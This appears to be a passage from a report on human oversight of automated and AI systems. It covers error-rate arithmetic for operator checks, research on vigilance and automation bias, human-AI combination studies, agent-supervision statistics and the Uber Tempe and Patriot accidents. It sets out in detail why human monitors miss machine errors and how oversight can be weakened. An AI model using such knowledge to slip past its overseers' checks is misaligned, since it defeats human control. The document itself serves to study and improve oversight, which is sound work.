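Suppose the network errs at rate e, and the user catches a share d of its errors but wrongly refuses a share f of its correct outputs. Per output, the user then removes ed errors and adds (1 − e)f on average. The two are equal when e = f ÷ (d + f), which is about 0.059 here. Below that error rate, the user's wrong refusals outnumber the corrections.

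This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. On the delivery mission, a wrong refusal leaves the recipient without a package, while a wrong delivery could kill someone. If letting a machine error through is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the expected harm per report at e = 0.02 is 100 × 0.02 = 2 units without the user and 100 × 0.004 + 0.049 ≈ 0.45 units with the user. The user is well worth having, even though the total number of errors more than doubles.

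A programme could choose the ratio of 100 to get a preferred answer. It can avoid that suspicion by publishing the ratio at which involving the user breaks even, which is (1 − e)f ÷ (ed), or about 3 here. Anyone who thinks a wrong delivery is more than about three times as bad as a wrong refusal should then want the user involved.

The ratio won't always favour a human operator. An operator who wrongly stops a ship's defences from firing at an incoming missile may lose the ship, which could be as bad as letting the system fire at the wrong aircraft. At a ratio of 1, this operator does more harm than good when e = 0.02.

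### Checking some of the outputs

An operator can check only the cases the robot asks about. In the earlier obstacle example, the robot would misjudge ten of 100 obstacles and asks about 15, including six of those ten. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, an operator who answers only those questions leaves 5.2 machine errors and spoils about 0.5 correct judgements. An operator who checks all 100 leaves two machine errors but spoils 4.5 correct judgements. Answering only the robot's questions therefore gives fewer total errors with much less work. But if a machine error does 100 times as much harm as a spoiled judgement, checking everything is much better.

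Systems with similar error rates can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A likely reason is that the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

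Operators who see only flagged cases depend on the machine to flag the right ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food-assistance payments, counting how many jurisdictions would meet a target for payment errors. If staff reviewed only flagged cases, the number fell from 21 to 17 when the AI flagged 60 percent of detectable errors instead of all of them. If staff also did some ordinary reviews, it fell only from 27 to 25. The delivery designers could similarly have the user check a few matches that the network reports with high confidence.

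### Measuring d on the machine's own errors

Testing users on photographs of random strangers can overstate d, which depends only on the strangers the network accepts. Suppose 40 of 1,000 strangers look like the recipient, and users reject half of these lookalikes and 97 percent of the others. They reject 95 percent overall. But the network accepts only 20 of the strangers, all of them lookalikes, and users catch about half of those, so d is 0.5. With e = 0.10 and f = 0.05, such a user reduces the error rate only from 0.100 to 0.095.

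*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures shared blind spots by excess joint error, which is how much more often the person and the machine are both wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. If each is wrong on 10 percent of pictures, both would be wrong on 1 percent under independence. If tests find both wrong on 4 percent, the excess is 3 percentage points, and the person can correct only 60 percent of the machine's errors instead of 90 percent.

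There is some reason to hope that people and networks fail on different pictures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that small alterations designed to fool a trained classifier affect people much less, and only under severe time limits. But it also cites a classic experiment in which programming teams working independently still made correlated mistakes, and a mathematical model that attributes such mistakes to inputs that are hard for everyone. A dark, wet street, for example, is hard for both the network and the user. The paper concludes that whether a particular person's mistakes are independent of a particular machine's has to be measured.

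The way designers organise the check also affects d. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes independence as an idealised case in which neither the person nor the machine sees the other's answer before deciding. A user who first reads "recipient found" is in a different position. Seeing the network's answer could change a user's judgement like this, with e = 0.10:

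| | User judges first | User sees the network's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the network is right | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy when the network is wrong | 90% | 45% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong deliveries per 1,000 reports | 10 | 55 |

Overall accuracy is the same in both columns, so a programme that reported only that figure would miss a more than fivefold increase in wrong deliveries. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* therefore recommends separate figures for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. These figures correspond to 1 − f and d, respectively.

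Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warned that computer aids can make decisions worse in ways that common assessment methods miss. They reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. The delivery designers could likewise have users judge the same pictures with and without the network's answer.

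Adding a second user reduces the miss rate less than it would if the two users' errors were independent. If each misses 20 percent of wrong matches independently, both miss 4 percent. But if 15 percent of wrong matches would fool anybody, adding users cannot bring the miss rate below 15 percent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that in groups of three human forecasters drawn from the most accurate tenth, all three were wrong on 2.95 percent of questions, about 20 times the 0.15 percent expected from independent errors. Forecasters who could see their teammates' forecasts were also somewhat more likely to be wrong together than those on different teams. A second user should therefore answer before seeing the first user's decision.

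### Caution and time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among ordinary events. In these terms, d is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The two rates usually rise and fall together, because a more suspicious user refuses more matches, both wrong and correct.

The simplest model of such tasks assumes that the strength of evidence against a match follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct matches and one for wrong ones. The user refuses any match for which this evidence exceeds a threshold. A user with d = 0.80 and f = 0.05 can move to d = 0.95 and f = 0.20 just by lowering the threshold. For 1,000 reports at e = 0.02, this reduces wrong deliveries from four to one but raises refusals of the real recipient from 49 to 196. If a wrong delivery is 100 times as bad as refusing the real recipient,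 the more cautious user does better. A contractor who reports only that users catch 95 percent of errors may have reached that figure by telling them to refuse far more often, so d and f should come from the same trial.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* also separates monitoring, which depends on timely signs, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to act. Testers should therefore count a correct refusal as a miss if it arrives after the handover. If users can recognise 80 percent of wrong matches but answer before the arms finish extending in only 30 percent of cases, d is 0.24.

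If a user with d = 0.80 and f = 0.05 fails to respond in time to one report in ten, the figures depend on the design:

| Design | Effect of silence | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers unless the user objects | The delivery goes ahead | 0.72 | 0.045 |
| The robot waits for approval | The robot keeps the package | 0.82 | 0.145 |

Both rows show the same person's judgements. A programme can't take a value of d measured on a screen where the robot waits for approval and use it for a robot that doesn't wait.

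### How many trials are enough

To show with 95 percent confidence that users miss fewer than 1 percent of the machine's errors, testers need to observe about 300 machine errors with no misses. If users missed 1 percent, the chance of their catching all n errors would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. A single miss raises the requirement to 473 errors.

A network with e = 0.02 makes about 300 errors in 15,000 ordinary runs. If each run takes two minutes, that is 500 hours of testing. Even estimating a d of about 0.8 to within 5 percentage points requires about 250 errors, or 12,500 runs. Measuring f is much easier, because the same network produces 980 correct reports in every 1,000 runs.

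Some decisions don't need such precision. If users catch 16 of 20 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from about 0.56 to 0.94. With e = 0.02, f = 0.05 and a cost ratio of 100, adding a user is justified if d is above about 0.025. The whole interval is above that threshold, so 20 errors are enough to justify adding a user. They are far too few to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because wrong deliveries would be about seven times as frequent at the bottom of the interval as at the top.

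Testers can save time by planting errors. They run the network on thousands of recorded pictures without any users, save its false matches, and mix these into the users' sessions. If one report in ten is a planted error, testers need 3,000 reports to collect 300 errors, instead of 15,000. The planted errors should be ones the network really made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

If testers plant so many errors that half of the matches are wrong, users will expect mistakes and check more carefully than they would on a real mission. Testers can run a smaller session at the normal error rate to see whether d changes. If testers also plant matches during real missions, the software must ensure that approving one doesn't release a package.

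Incentives can also distort the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and making sure overrides don't hurt their careers when managers measure throughput. If the Navy graded users on deliveries per hour, a trial without that pressure would probably overstate d.

### Eight measures of a division of work

A trial of d and f needs a working screen, but designers can look for signs of trouble earlier. Eric Johnson, an aerospace engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led a project for NASA that developed eight measures for comparing divisions of work between pilots and cockpit automation. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, defines them roughly as follows, with examples added here from the delivery mission:

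| Measure | What the analyst records | Sign of trouble in the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Number and duration of the person's actions | The user has to steer one robot while checking the other's match |
| Coherency | Share of functions that belong entirely to one party | The user and the network each control part of the steering |
| Mismatched responsibility and authority | Functions that one party performs and another answers for | The network releases the package and the user is responsible |
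| Interruptions | How often the machine breaks into the person's work | A battery warning covers the recipient's face |
| Boundary conditions | Time the machine spends in conditions it can't handle | Heavy rain for half the route |
| Adaptation to context | Whether the controls suit how the person is working at the time | A hurried user has to go through six menus |
| Stability | Share of actions that the person couldn't predict | Approval requests come without warning |
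| Mission performance | Results, including safety | Late or wrong deliveries |

The project tested the measures with a computer model of a pilot that flew 360 simulated approaches to Los Angeles under four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual. The pilot performed an average of 543 actions per flight in the most automated arrangement and 773 in the mostly manual one. The average was highest, at 902, when the automation managed the route and the pilot managed the descent. In that arrangement, the pilot had to both operate the controls and monitor the automation.

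Eric Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the pilot's work without reducing the total. That conclusion is too strong, because pilots averaged 30 percent fewer actions in the most automated arrangement. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the number of actions also varied widely between flights. The result for the mixed arrangement is more useful to the Navy, because it suggests that splitting a function between the user and the automation can create more work than giving the whole function to either one.

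The number of functions with mismatched responsibility and authority fell from three in the most automated arrangement to two, one and then zero in the mostly manual one. Each mismatch creates monitoring work, because a person who must answer for a result has to check how the machine is producing it. When the simulated pilot was too busy, it usually dropped monitoring first, because the modellers had given monitoring low priority. That priority is a plausible assumption rather than a finding about pilots, and it suggests that testers should measure d when the user is busiest.

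These mismatches can have legal consequences. Amy Pritchett, one of the two researchers behind the five requirements for function allocation, raised the issue in a talk covered in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command remains legally responsible for a flight however much of it is automated. A delivery user who can only watch could be in a similar position. Requiring the user's approval reduces the mismatch by giving the user authority over the handover, provided the user has enough time and evidence to exercise it.

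No arrangement did best on every measure. When air traffic control delayed the descent, the more automated flights spent over 40 percent longer away from the planned vertical path than the more manual ones. With an unexpected tailwind, the more manual flights did worse. Designers should therefore avoid combining the eight measures into one score, because that could hide a serious weakness in one kind of situation. The measures also need testing with real people, as Eric Johnson acknowledges.

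### Rating interventions by what they prevented

Flight testers already write down when a pilot has to take over from automation, but not in a standard form. Robert Joslin, a former military test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed the Pilot Intervention Rating Scale in the magazine Defense Acquisition (2025). An evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about whether the pilot intervened, whether the flight could continue under normal procedures and whether anyone's safety was in danger. The answers lead to a score from 1 to 6:

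| What the pilot avoided | Pilot used an existing procedure | Pilot improvised or adapted one |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience with no effect on safety | 1 | 2 |
| Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

For the delivery robots, a user who stopped a catastrophic handover by pressing the cancel button would score 5, while one who had no suitable button and stopped it by steering the robot into a hedge would score 6. The difference matters for safety grades because the military standard's semi-autonomous category relies on predetermined ways of intervening. The second user's resourcefulness was valuable, but a programme can't count on the next user thinking of the hedge.

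Joslin tried the scale on voluntary reports to a US aviation safety database. A search for words related to "automation" and "intervention" found 139 reports. After reading them, he kept the 35 in which a pilot had intervened in an automated task. He gave a score of 5 to a report in which the cockpit guidance showed the aircraft on course when it was about to miss the runway. He gave a 1 to a report in which the automation was flying at 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250.

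The summary of *Application of a Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* states that most interventions had high scores, corresponding to emergencies. Joslin, in *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a 2026 talk on the same research, describes a roughly even split between emergencies and normal conditions. His scoring rules put any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing at the top level, even if the manoeuvre was simple. The share of high scores therefore depends partly on when pilots intervened.

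The scale's larger limitation is that it rates only interventions. Pilots who fail to notice a problem don't intervene, so d can't be estimated from successful interventions alone. Voluntary reports also don't show how many flights went well without an intervention. Flight tests can supply the missing figures if testers record every machine error, including those the pilot missed.

The article in Defense Acquisition also recommends checking whether each intervention was appropriate or reduced the safety margin, which is essential for estimating f. In 1,000 delivery trials with e = 0.02, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, users would refuse 65 matches. Of these, 16 would stop a wrong delivery and 49 would turn away the real recipient. Counting all 65 refusals as useful would overstate the users' contribution about fourfold.

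### When to restore autonomy

The same formula can show that a machine should work alone. If a missed machine error is C times as harmful as a wrong override, the operator does more harm than good when C × e × d is less than (1 − e)f. With C = 100, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, this happens when e is below about one in 1,600. Testers would need about 4,800 runs without an error to show that with 95 percent confidence. If C is 10,000, the threshold is about one in 160,000 and testers would need about 480,000 error-free runs. When mishaps would be catastrophic, a low error rate will therefore seldom justify removing a capable operator.

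A very low d is a more likely reason to remove the user. If users have so little time that they catch almost nothing, they mostly contribute wrong refusals. Before removing them, designers should find out whether an earlier warning or a better picture would help. Removing the user also doesn't make the network safe enough to work alone. In the Navy's case, the function could return to a more demanding control category, and the programme would have to supply evidence that it didn't need while the user was there.

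An improved network needs new measurements of both d and e. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors in 1,000 reports, 80 of them easy to spot and 20 hard. Users catch 90 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones, so d is 0.8. An update removes all the easy errors. The network now makes one-fifth as many errors, but d has fallen to 0.4 because only the hard ones remain. Calculations using the old d would predict four wrong deliveries in 1,000 reports, but there would be 12.

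Designers can also limit restored autonomy to conditions where the evidence supports it. If the network is accurate enough on dry afternoons but not in the rain, as might happen, ordinary code could read rain and light sensors and call the user when necessary. The designers would need separate values of e, d and f for each condition, and a user who now works only in bad weather may get out of practice.

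Once the robot works alone, nobody will notice if its error rate rises. A person could check one delivery in 20 afterwards, but this would be slow to reveal a rise. If e rose to 0.02, the robots would make about 20 wrong deliveries in the next 1,000, and there would be a 36 percent chance that the 50 checks had found none of them. That might be tolerable for groceries. With hazardous packages, the designers would have to keep a check before the handover, done by either a person or ordinary software.

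## How well human operators catch machine errors

The Navy's case for reducing autonomy assumes that a person who can stop a machine will do so correctly and in time. Psychologists have tested such assumptions since the 1940s and found that people catch many machine errors, but fewer when errors are rare, when they have other work to do and when the machine has usually been right. Errors should be rare in any weapon the Navy would certify, which would make them harder for its operators to catch.

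### Why monitoring gets worse

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines quickly. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and press a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 percent in the second. Over the next hour the figure rose only to 28 percent. A delivery user who supervised one 30-minute mission after another would spend most of the shift at this lower level of vigilance.

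Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, used a simple flight simulation in which participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. Participants who only had to watch the gauges also did well, so boredom can't be the whole explanation. People with several tasks move their attention away from the one that seems to be going well.

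Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task with accurate gauges. Half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem that the gauges showed, its users responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the bad advice about 65 percent of the time.

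Errors in an AI system's recommendations can mislead even trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

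Automation can also reduce situation awareness, but this depends on what people do with the attention it frees. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) reviewed driving studies in *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving on Workload and Situation Awareness*. Drivers whose cars controlled both speed and steering completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen as manual drivers. They were less aware of the road than manual drivers while doing such tasks, but could be more aware if the experimenters told them to look for objects around them. This may help explain why the nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's study had better awareness with more automation.

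Loss of skill takes longer to appear. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it is a problem for any design that calls on a person only when the machine performs poorly.

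### People and AI compared with the better of the two

These experiments show that people miss machine errors, but a poor monitor may still be better than none. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

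| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone would have outperformed the pair. The bottom two rows matter most to a programme that wants to add an operator. Adding a person usually improves the machine's results if that person is better than the machine at the task, and usually worsens them if the person is worse.

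Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. In both, people saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone made 27 errors per 100 items in each task. With the hotel reviews, people and the AI together made 31, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. With the birds, they made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

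This weakens the case for involving the delivery user if the network becomes better than people at recognising faces. But most of these experiments count every error equally. Under the error formula, a user who wrongly refuses many real recipients may still be worth having if each wrong delivery does far more harm than a wrong refusal. The sample also leaves out tasks that neither the human nor the machine can do alone, such as attaching the hose in the robotics contest.

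The average is a poor guide to any particular design, because almost 98 percent of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. In nearly all of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average of +0.22 was too uncertain to show a benefit.

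More recent medical research suggests that changing how people and machines work together can help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors. The researchers pooled diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately, so no model could sway a doctor. This design supports having the delivery user judge the picture before seeing the network's match. The study doesn't show that a person who watches a machine and occasionally overrules it would do as well.

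*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, and did 44 percent less reading. The trial had no group with AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the combination was better than the AI. But it is good evidence that people with AI can do better than people alone outside the laboratory.

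### How often people correct AI agents

Users of AI agents already do this kind of supervision. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied people using its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

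That change could be sensible or dangerous, because an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show how well they judge the requests, because if 95 percent were harmless, a user who judged every one correctly would approve 95 percent. To measure how well users supervise an agent, researchers need to collect requests that users should have refused and count how many they did refuse.

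### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of the last few seconds:

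| Seconds before impact | Driving system | What an attentive operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Perhaps nothing, since the car is leaving a curve |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | A person entering the left lane |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, with no record of her movement | The same person, closer |
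| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking for one second | No alert |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | The alert |

Whenever the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

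Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the system wouldn't brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Investigators who went back at night found that the streetlights lit the woman's path well enough for the operator to see it. But the tablet in the car showed only the route and the car's movement, so it did not show that the system had mistaken the woman for a vehicle.

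She could also take control immediately by braking or steering. But she couldn't easily foresee whether the car would brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have waited to see. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, so waiting one second would have left 0.9 seconds.

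The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The actual operator looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes that the car had been moving on public roads, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking down, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same road.

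Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the、few times it checked, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance.

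The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. That conclusion is too sweeping, since people monitored the gauges well when they had no other task. It is also hard to tell how much of her distraction came from trusting the car, because some people watch their phones while driving ordinary cars. But a company that depends on operators reacting within four seconds at any point in a long shift should expect some of them to be looking elsewhere.

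### The Patriot losses

Patriot crews had more time than the Tempe operator and were paying attention. Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

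The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the air-defence crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic signal that prompts a friendly aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

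The battery's crew lacked information that could have exposed the mistake. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through another battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

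The crew could also have waited, as the Ministry of Defence found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The crew had a usable control and enough time for a delay to help, but no reason to predict that the Tornado's symbol would change.

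After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

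In this case, the officer had a working check on the system and used it, but a command intended to prepare the system also allowed it to fire. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An interdependency table that listed only "can put launchers on standby" would not have shown this risk. The analyst would also have needed to ask what happens when someone takes the launchers off standby.

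The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's account, which differs. One battery mistook the jet for a missile, and a second battery did the same seconds later. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Both accounts could be right about the order if Central Command treated the instruction to ready the launchers as an order to fire. In both, the operators had very little time and misleading information. If Central Command is right about the matching reports, adding more people to check them would have helped little, because everyone was relying on the same kind of mistaken track.

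Patriot's record against real missiles was good. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The trouble was the number of friendly aircraft, since the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

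With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose it mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. It would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so 31 percent of its missile reports would be wrong. A crew trained to trust the system would not realize this, and experience of heavy missile attacks in exercises might make the crew less suspicious.

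The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. But *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a Navy-sponsored study, concludes that an effective defence may require more automation when decision times are very short. An operator who carefully checks every track might save a friendly Tornado, but might also take too long to stop a real missile and lose the battery.

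Patriot's classification rules were fixed, and its engineers could read them. A learned model's failures may be harder for an operator to anticipate. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that such models can perform poorly on data that differs only slightly from their training data, so people may suddenly have to take on new work. It found little research or guidance on testing people and AI together under those conditions, when an operator's help matters most.

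### Blame without control

Some critics think that putting a person in the loop can make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

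In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then justify using flawed algorithms while shifting responsibility from the agencies that chose them to the staff who use them. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they adopt either.

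The aftermath in Tempe partly supports Elish. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor first and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign legal blame, but the legal outcome was similar. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But she did have some real control, since she would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. A fair account has to include both her choice to watch television and Uber's choice to rely on one unsupervised person.

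Operators were not always blamed in the Patriot cases. US investigators concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 loss, Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. But Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers, because he should have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. An organisation can easily decide afterwards that the right action was obvious.

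Elish's argument is mainly about who answers for an accident, and an operator could be blamed unfairly for some accidents and still prevent many others. Green's argument is more serious for the Navy because he questions whether operators prevent accidents at all. He demands evidence before adoption, so a programme would have to test its operators before claiming a less critical software category.

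### Evidence for remedies

Defenders of human oversight reply that most of these failures come from poor working arrangements, and that better screens, training and job design can fix them. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

Adding explanations is one of the weaker ways to help operators catch machine errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. Interfaces that make people think first have done better. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that, for example, asked for the user's own decision before showing the AI's. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, participants liked them least, so operators may look for ways around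 them.

Training helps with some errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the evidence behind its advice, though still not all of it. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) warned participants about automation bias. The participants then followed fewer wrong recommendations but were just as likely to miss problems the aid hadn't mentioned. Such training might help the delivery user catch a false match on the screen but do little to help them notice a thief the robot has missed.

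Planting errors makes errors less rare, which matters because people often miss rare things. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in images resembling baggage scans missed 7 percent of them when half of the images contained a tool, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people catch more when targets became rare again. Much of the effect came from people becoming more willing to say that a target was there. Planted errors could therefore lead users to refuse more real recipients as well as more strangers.

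Having operators do the automated task themselves for part of a session also helps them catch errors. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had some participants take over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session. When the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than participants who had monitored it throughout. A delivery user could steer the robot for part of each route, though the designers would have to check that this didn't cause more accidents than it prevented. Steering might also slow the user's loss of skill.

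Adding a second operator may not help catch machine errors. The 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems and to follow bad advice. Uber went back to two operators after the crash, and the NTSB welcomed the change, but two people watching the same road for the same rare event may both relax. A second operator could still help by noticing that the first is looking at a phone, which is much easier to detect than a machine error.

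After the crash, Uber installed a new camera system that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. These measures addressed what went wrong in Tempe, but the NTSB gives no figures for how much they improved detection. A camera can also show only where somebody is looking, and the Patriot crew missed the machine's error while looking at the screen.

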